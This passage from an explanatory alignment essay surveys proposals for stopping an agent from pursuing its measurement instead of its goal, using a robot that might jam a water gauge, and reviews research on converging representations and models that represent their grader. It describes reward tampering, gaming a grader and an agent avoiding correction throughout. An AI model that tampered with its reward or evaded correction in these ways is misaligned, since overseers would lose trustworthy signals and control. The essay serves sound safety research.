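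The theorem also doesn't prove the second claim, that varied minds will form these concepts. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect that they will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that makes the parts independent, so it suits a system that has to predict one part from another with limited memory. It is also the largest variable recoverable from each part, so it suits a system that can't rely on any single input.

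### Whether trained networks converge

People share many concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which they couldn't do if they had to consider every possible meaning. But people also share a brain design, so comparing people with machines, or different kinds of machines with each other, is more telling.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks become more alike as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. Their proposed explanation is that all the networks are approaching the same statistical model of reality. A network turns each input into a list of numbers. To compare two networks, researchers can give one photographs and the other the matching captions, then check whether photographs with similar lists have captions with similar lists.

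*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the measured similarity between networks came from the method. Some measures compare the whole pattern of similarities among the items. These measures give even unrelated networks a score above zero, and that score rises with the length of the lists of numbers that represent the items, which are longer in larger networks. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs, and two with 48 each offer 2,304, so larger networks have more chances of a lucky match.

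To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that photographs no longer went with their captions, repeated the procedure, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Most of the convergence on the global measures disappeared. The networks still tended to give an item the same neighbours, though not at the same distances. If a photograph of an oak is closest to photographs of a beech and a pine, their captions tend to be neighbours too. Chance explains little of this, because with 1,000 items and 10 neighbours each, unrelated networks would share only 10/999 of them, or about 1%.

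The dispute has continued. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction for picking the best pair of layers can remove a global trend, so wider convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between local and global results hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that the measures are inconsistent with one another.

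Two minds can share a concept like "tree" if they group the same things together, even if they disagree about how different an oak is from a pine. Agreement about neighbours is therefore more relevant here than agreement about distances, so the evidence that has held up best is encouraging for the hypothesis.

It is weaker evidence about minds in general, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and attributed the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. On one common global measure of similarity, networks with random settings scored 0.864 and trained ones scored 0.612, so training made them less alike by this measure. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure, among others, is inflated, so the exact figures may be unreliable. *Convergence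 Without Understanding* also found that the models were most alike in how they process their input and less alike in how they get from there to an answer. They were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

Agreement between networks also doesn't settle what their shared states are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* connects the debate to the disjunction problem and warns that, without an account of what determines their content, convergence could reflect spurious correlations. Suppose the farmer trains a hundred robots with the same gauge, and all develop the state *F* that switches on when the gauge reads "full". Their agreement would show that *F* is useful in that barn, but any doubt about whether *F* refers to the water or the gauge would apply to all hundred.

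### From balls to monogamy

Wentworth and Lorell mostly illustrate their theory with gases, dice and trees, but people who worry about AI are usually thinking of less tangible things. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 essay by someone who had been studying Wentworth and Lorell's work, criticizes the literature for rarely discussing "friendship", "loyalty" or "goodness" and for being vague about how the mathematics applies to its examples. It proposes test cases ranging from balls (and a particular ball called Bluey), oranges and a volume of gas, through dogs (and one called Fido), to monogamy and consciousness. It doesn't yet establish whether any of them is a natural latent.

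Readers' comments under the essay suggest that some human concepts will not be natural abstractions. Chairs, including stools, rocking chairs and airline seats, may have in common only that one person can sit on them, which matters to creatures that sit. Dogs tend to sort objects by size and texture, whereas people sort them by shape. Another reader asks whether honesty would mean anything to a mind far more capable than ours. People who set ant traps deceive the ants, but nobody calls them dishonest, perhaps because honesty applies only between those who communicate as rough equals. If so, an AI could fully understand the human concept without applying it to its own dealings with people.

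The second claim doesn't require every human concept to be natural, so these examples don't refute it. They matter more for the third claim, because much of what people want from an AI depends on concepts near the monogamy end of the list, for which nobody has yet done the mathematics.

### The grader is a natural concept too

If every claim in the hypothesis is true, though, the robot has a variable for the water level, and the designers can find it. The robot also has a variable for the gauge reading, which meets the same conditions. The reading can be recovered from either the camera image or the number that the gauge sends to the reward program. Once the reading is known, a smudge on the lens gives no information about noise in the cable. So the reading is a natural latent over the camera image and the signal in the cable, just as the level is a natural latent over the two sides of the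 tank.

Jamming the gauge breaks the connection between the level and the reading, but neither variable's naturalness depends on that connection. The camera and the reward program still register the same reading, and the two sides of the tank still show the same level.

Højmark and colleagues make the same point about language models, as a reason to trust their method. They describe the user, the grader and the developer as "natural abstractions" that any capable model has strong reason to represent, and they expect these representations to become clearer as models improve. Their method depends on this because documents about "the grader" can change a model's beliefs only if the model has a matching concept. But a model with a clear concept of its grader can also have a goal about it. Like Lewis's appeal to natural properties, natural latents help to rule out strange, patched-together goals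 but leave open whether the goal is about the level or the reading.

Artificial things can also become natural in Wentworth's sense. An exam grade is a human invention, but it leaves traces in transcripts, databases, letters of admission and conversations with parents, so anyone who wants to predict a student's life needs the concept. The grade may even meet the conditions better than the understanding it is supposed to measure, because each record gives the grade exactly, while any one page of a student's work gives only a rough idea of what they understand. If a learner tends to pick up whatever is recorded most cleanly in many places, it may learn the measurement more easily than the thing being measured.

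There are also far more than two candidates. Robert Adragna, who has studied the hypothesis in a research fellowship, asks which of the many natural latents in a set of data an AI should learn. Ten dogs share whatever makes them dogs, but any smaller group also has something in common. Ten dogs can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and each group might have its own natural latent.

One reply is that designers can also specify the parts whose common feature they want, rather than relying on naturalness alone. "Whatever the left and right sides of the water have in common" picks out the water level, not the gauge reading. Designers must choose the parts carefully. Two dials connected to a single float have the float's position in common, and a stuck float would mislead both, whereas two gauges that work separately have only the water in common. Specifying the parts describes the target more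 exactly, but designers must still identify those parts inside the robot's model and then make the robot pursue what they have found.

### Choosing the concept inside the model

Designers might do this by editing the trained system. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI alignment research, says the aim is to "retarget its search". Designers would look inside the AI for a component that works like a utility function, then change the AI's planning to use the user's values wherever it now uses that component. Those values would be expressed in concepts the AI already has.

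Suppose the farmer's robot scores each plan by the probability of a "full" reading, so it would jam an unlocked gauge. The designers find the robot's internal variable for the water level and connect the planner to it, and the robot pumps instead. Nothing else changes, so it still predicts the needle as well as before. This method is attractive because the goal no longer depends on which hypothesis best fits the rewards. Training on the gauge taught the robot what a water level is, even if it also taught it to pursue the reading, and the designers use that concept of water level to correct the goal.

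Designers can exchange the robot's target for another only if the robot has a planner that is separate from its goal. A robot that pumps because of many small habits, or many of the "shards" that Pope and Turner describe, has no single place where they could make the exchange.

The designers must also find the right variable. For the tank, they can set up a case where they know the answer, such as an empty tank with a jammed gauge and a working overflow pipe, and see which of the robot's variables changes, without letting the robot act. This becomes harder when people can't check the answer themselves. A variable for "what the farmer would conclude" will then pass every test the farmer can devise, for the same reason that the human simulator answers every training question correctly.

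Even the right variable may be a poor target. The robot's model of the level is accurate in the situations it has encountered, but a planner can search through situations it hasn't. Suppose the planner considers 1,000 unfamiliar plans, and for 1% of them the model wrongly predicts a full tank with near certainty. The planner will rank those ten plans above pumping, which scores 0.90, and carry out one of them. The robot will then fail to fill the tank, even though its goal is about the actual level.

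The experiment that suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of its grader showed that developers can sometimes find a concept inside a model and weaken its influence. Making a different concept the target of the model's planning is harder, and the edit might not last. If the farmer keeps rewarding the robot according to the gauge, training can reconnect the planner to the gauge reading. Højmark and colleagues suggest that large amounts of reinforcement learning could reshape a model's concepts until ordinary documents no longer describe them well. Designers would then have to find the model's concept of the water level again after each round of training, and the model might be harder to interpret by then.

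## Other ways to tie a goal to its referent

Designers could build the agent so that it has no reason to tamper with the measurement, instead of retargeting a trained system. Researchers proposed several ways to do this between 2011 and 2020, and supported them with proofs, worked examples and small simulations rather than trials on large trained models.

### Scoring states instead of future scores

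Demski's solution to the easy problem of wireheading was for the agent to score each plan with its present utility function instead of predicting its later reward. The difficulty is to give such a function to an agent that hasn't yet learned its world-model. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed agents that score outcomes by a utility function they are still learning. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, described an agent that first finds the most probable model *q* of its surroundings, given the history *h* of its actions and observations. It then calculates

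*u*(*h*) = Σ_z P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*_q(*h*, *z*)

where *z* is a possible sequence of hidden states in the model.

Hibbard's first example has three switches, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* copies the previous value of *s*, and *v* copies the previous value of *r*. The new *s* is on if exactly one of *r* and *v* was on, except that 1% of the time this result is reversed. The agent sees *s* and *v* but never *r*, and it scores a point whenever its guess matches *r*. The agent also has a delusion box that can replace what it sees.

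The agent gains nothing from the box, because the box would hide the evidence it needs. While it watches *s*, it can always guess *r* correctly. With the box on, the random errors would accumulate, and after 100 steps its guesses would be right only about 66% of the time. But Hibbard notes that if the switches were perfectly predictable, an agent with an accurate model would place no extra value on observing them.

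Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard showed how this solves the delusion box problem only for specific cases. He also had to assume that the designers could describe the goal before the agent had a model to apply the description to. For a goal such as "John Smith is healthy", they might supply a name, an address and photographs, and the agent would search its model for a match, but it might find none or several.

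The designers could use labelled examples instead, as for the bridges. *Stable Pointers to Value II* adds that if the model changes, the system can relearn its test from the same examples, which would help with de Blanc's ontological crises. But the test could still refer to the labelling rather than to what the labels describe.

A goal about modelled states also doesn't protect against tampering if it refers to the wrong state, such as the gauge reading. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that would tamper because its utility function, though it takes the state as input, scores the reward signal after any tampering.

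They also show that a slight dependence on the signal does little harm. If changing the gauge's mechanism alters the utility of any outcome by at most ε, then jamming scores at most 0.2 + ε. Pumping scores 0.9, so the robot pumps whenever ε is below 0.7.

Even when the goal uses the right variable, the robot can act only on its model's estimate of it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) accepts that any learned model is an approximation and that its errors become errors in the utility function. A planner can exploit those errors, as it could in the retargeted robot. The essay *agi will have learnt utility functions* describes the planner as effectively an adversary of the model that scores its plans.

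### Treating reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter wanted to avoid writing the goal down. In their *value reinforcement learning*, the agent starts with several candidate utility functions and a probability for each. A reward of 1 in some state is evidence for the candidates that give that state a value of 1. The agent tries to maximize the true function and uses reward only as evidence about which candidate that is.

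This is not enough to stop tampering. Suppose the robot thinks the farmer wants the tank full with probability 2/3 and empty with probability 1/3. Reward is 1 when he gets what he wants and 0 otherwise, and the pump never fails. Pumping satisfies him with probability 2/3. But the robot could leave the tank empty and fix the reward at 1. It would take an empty tank with a reward of 1 as proof that he wanted the tank empty, so it gives this plan a success probability of 1.

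Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove that, without a further restriction, such an agent values every action exactly as a reward-maximiser does. In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), Armstrong had already analysed when agents that learn their values have this kind of motive to influence what they learn.

The restriction compares two probabilities for every state *s* that an action might lead to. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the agent will receive reward *r* there, allowing for any tampering. *C*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the state's true utility is *r*, according to the agent's present beliefs about the candidates. The agent may take an action only if

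*B*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*r* | *s*)

for every reward and every state the action might produce. If the robot leaves the tank empty and fixes the reward at 1, then *B* is 1 for that reward. But *C* is only 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan. Pumping with an honest reward passes, since both probabilities are 2/3.

Among the permitted actions, the value of an action *a* reduces to

*V*(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × *C*(*u*) × *u*(*s*)

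summed over states *s* and candidates *u*. The reward has disappeared from the formula. The robot scores pumping at 2/3 and leaving the tank empty at 1/3, so it pumps.

The robot can still learn from the reward that follows. The rule requires only that the belief it expects to hold after the reward, on average, equal its present belief. Everitt and Hutter adapted this principle from Armstrong. If the robot instead maximised the formula directly over a series of decisions, updating its probabilities as it went, it would foresee that its later self would want something different. It would then have a reason to stop learning, just as the agent collecting rocks avoided the person who would have corrected it.

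The designers only need to query the two probabilities. They don't have to list the ways of tampering or find the robot's beliefs about tampering inside a neural network. Everitt and Hutter tried this in a simulation with 20 states. Each state combined one of five ordinary situations with one of four conditions of the reward channel: accurate, reversed in sign, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. The agents could go to any state, and there were ten candidate utility functions.

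The reward-maximiser always chose a state where the channel was stuck at 3. The restricted agent calculated the candidates' probabilities from two states where the researchers knew the channel was accurate. Under most settings, the rule then allowed it to choose only states with an accurate channel.

The rule can miss tampering that leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the robot thought the farmer equally likely to want the tank full or empty, a fault that swapped rewards of 0 and 1 would satisfy the rule. The robot would have no motive to cause this fault, but if it occurred, the robot would learn the opposite of what the farmer wanted. Everitt and Hutter assume that the reward is accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes.

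The farmer's gauge violates that assumption because it is sometimes wrong on its own. The method treats an honest reward as exactly equal to the true utility, so a single round in which the overflow pipe shows a full tank and the gauge doesn't would eliminate "he wants the tank full". The chance that the level and the reading agree in all 100 rounds is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The candidate "he wants a 'full' reading" would survive every round. Once it is the only candidate left, *B* and *C* are both 1 for a jammed gauge, and the rule permits jamming.

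Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that such candidates fit every reward, tampered with or not, but suggest that they may start with too little probability to ever matter. Allowing for noise would keep the other candidate from being ruled out, but the gauge's mistakes would still count against it. The theorem also covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and they list extending it to longer sequences as an open question.

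### Planning for the worst hypothesis

An agent that can't settle what its goal is about can still be cautious. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses, that the reading counts and that the level does. If it weights them by their probabilities, it behaves like the robot with a mixed goal, and jams once the probability that the reading counts exceeds 5/6 (about 0.83). If it instead judges each action by whichever hypothesis is worse for that action, pumping scores 0.86 and jamming scores 0.2, so it pumps. It does so however unequal the probabilities are, as long as it still considers both hypotheses.

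*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) turns this into a general design. The agent collects models of the world, from most to least probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then scores each plan by its lowest expected reward in any of those models and follows the plan with the highest score.

Such an agent rarely tries anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor, who could be a person, choose for it. It is more likely to do this when the mentor seems able to do much better, and it always does so when every plan has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks less and less often. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose heads or tails, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent comes to choose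 heads more than half the time.

They point out that an ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from experimenting with wireheading, as in Cohen's example of the camera. If the robot considers the two hypotheses equally likely, it loses 0.28 by spending an evening jamming the gauge and gains an expected 0.07 on every later evening, provided that the experiment shows which hypothesis is true and the robot can repair the gauge afterwards. The experiment is worth running if more than four evenings remain after it. A pessimistic robot doesn't try it, because it judges the experiment by the hypothesis that the level counts, under which jamming only wastes an evening.

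The gauge's mistakes can also undermine this protection. If the robot can hear the overflow pipe, each round of pumping provides an average of about 0.29 bits of evidence for the reading over the level. If the two start at equal odds, the reading will have more than 95% of the probability after about 15 rounds. With β at 0.95, the robot then stops considering the level. Raising β to 0.999999 delays this only until about the 70th round.

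Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem offers another protection. For any event that has never happened, they construct a model that matches the true one until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the agent has observed can count against this model more than against the truth. If the agent considers it, causing the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

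1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the true model's initial probability and *c* is the constructed model's initial probability divided by *w*. If *w* is 1/2 and *c* is 1/1,000, guaranteeing a probability of 99% requires β to be 0.999995. A robot this pessimistic would probably leave the gauge alone even if it were nearly certain that the reading counts, because jamming has no precedent.

But cleaning the gauge has no precedent either, so the robot may wait for the farmer to do it first. If the farmer ever jams the gauge as a test, the theorem no longer covers jamming. There is also no practical algorithm for a powerful version of the agent, which would have to track an enormous set of models. Cohen and Hutter call their argument about wireheading informal and say readers should take its worrying half more seriously than its reassuring half.

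### Letting people judge the hypotheses

Pessimism can stop a wrong hypothesis from doing damage, but it doesn't correct it. Demski hopes to correct it by having people judge the hypotheses directly. He doubts that more counterexamples would be enough, because designers can't foresee every way a system might fool its own classifier, particularly if the system keeps learning while the classifier stays the same.

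The farmer could describe an imaginary farm with a full tank and no gauge, and say that this counts as success. It would not count if the goal were about the gauge's reading. This case could not occur in an ordinary training round, because without a gauge there would be no reward.

Fairly few such answers could outweigh a lot of training. Suppose the farmer answers correctly 95% of the time and both hypotheses allow for his mistakes. On average, each answer then favours the level over the reading by 0.9 × log₂ 19, or about 3.8 bits, so about 75 answers would cancel the 286 bits that the reading gains from 1,000 rounds of pumping. In Demski's sketch, the system would also try to predict people's verdicts when choosing between hypotheses, so the farmer wouldn't have to reject every bad one himself.

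However, a hypothesis can treat the two kinds of evidence differently. "The reading counts on real farms and the level counts on imaginary ones" fits all the rewards and all the answers. It takes only slightly longer to describe than either simple hypothesis, and a robot that adopted it would jam the gauge, because the robot acts only on real farms. A goal of giving whatever answer the farmer would give also fits, as it did for the bridges.

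The farmer would reject both hypotheses if he could see them stated plainly, so the proposal depends on the readable explanations that Demski asks for.

Demski compares his proposal to *approval-directed agents*, which choose each action by how much a person would approve of it instead of planning to maximise approval over time. Both designs rely more on people's judgment. Designers of approval-directed agents still have to work out whether to trust the learned model of people's judgments and how to compete with agents that plan ahead.

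### Finding what several instruments have in common

A system might also find the referent by working backwards from its sensor data to what caused it. In another Arbital entry, *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines a teacher showing an AI which objects are strawberries. The AI receives only pixels from a webcam, but the teacher means that something *causing* the pixels is a strawberry, not the pixels themselves.

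Suppose the tank has three gauges, each right 95% of the time, with independent errors. After pumping, each reads "full" with probability 0.86. If the pumping were all they had in common, any two would both read "full" with probability 0.86², or about 0.74. The actual probability is 0.9 × 0.95² + 0.1 × 0.05², or about 0.81, so they must have something else in common.

The third gauge can't be the explanation. When it fails to read "full", the other two both read "full" 29% of the time, compared with 12% if they were independent. Only the water level explains the whole pattern, because the gauges are independent once the level is known. This method therefore picks out the level rather than the pump, which comes earlier in the chain, or any single reading, which comes later. The method applies the mediation condition for natural latents to instruments.

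Two gauges would not be enough to work out the hidden variable. Their readings have four possible combinations, which give three independent frequencies, but there are five unknowns: how often the tank is full, and how often each gauge reads "full" when the tank is full and when it isn't. Three gauges give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns, which is generally enough to work out everything except which of the two hidden states is "full". The designers can settle that if they know the gauges are usually right.

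Adding instruments is a different remedy from finding their common cause. A robot that wants all three gauges to read "full" scores 0.9 × 0.95³ + 0.1 × 0.05³, or about 0.77, for pumping and 1 for jamming all three. The extra gauges make jamming harder but don't change what the robot wants. For a similar reason, Arbital warns against testing a solution on a toy problem in which the sensor always matches the referent.

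Designers could instead try to train the agent not to tamper with its instruments. In a comment on Arbital, Yudkowsky considers what would happen if someone else interfered with the agent's reward button. An agent that had learned only to avoid its own tampering might be misled. He is more hopeful that an agent that had identified the cause would keep pursuing it. He still thinks training against tampering is worth trying, because in the best case an agent might learn to identify causes in order to avoid tampering.

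The method finds whatever the instruments share, so it would go wrong with three gauges on one float just as it would with two dials. Designers therefore need instruments that they know fail in different ways. They must also get the robot to rank its plans by the variable the method finds.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Why the robot would leave the gauge alone | What the proposal needs | What can still go wrong |
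|---|---|---|---|
| Score modelled states with the present goal | Jamming adds no water | A correct goal, matched to the right part of an accurate model | The goal picks out the reading, or the planner exploits an error in the model |
| Value reinforcement learning | The rule forbids actions that would distort the evidence | An honest reward channel and suitable candidate goals | The gauge's mistakes eliminate the right candidate |
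| Pessimism | Jamming is bad in the worst case the robot considers | Enough pessimism, a safe mentor and vast computing power | The robot drops the right hypothesis, or someone sets a precedent for jamming |
| Feedback on hypotheses | People reject the hypothesis that the reading counts | Explanations of the robot's hypotheses that people can follow | The robot treats real and imaginary cases differently, or aims at people's answers |
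| Common cause of several instruments | Jamming a gauge doesn't change the cause of the readings | Instruments with independent faults | The instruments share a nearer cause, or the robot finds the level without pursuing it |
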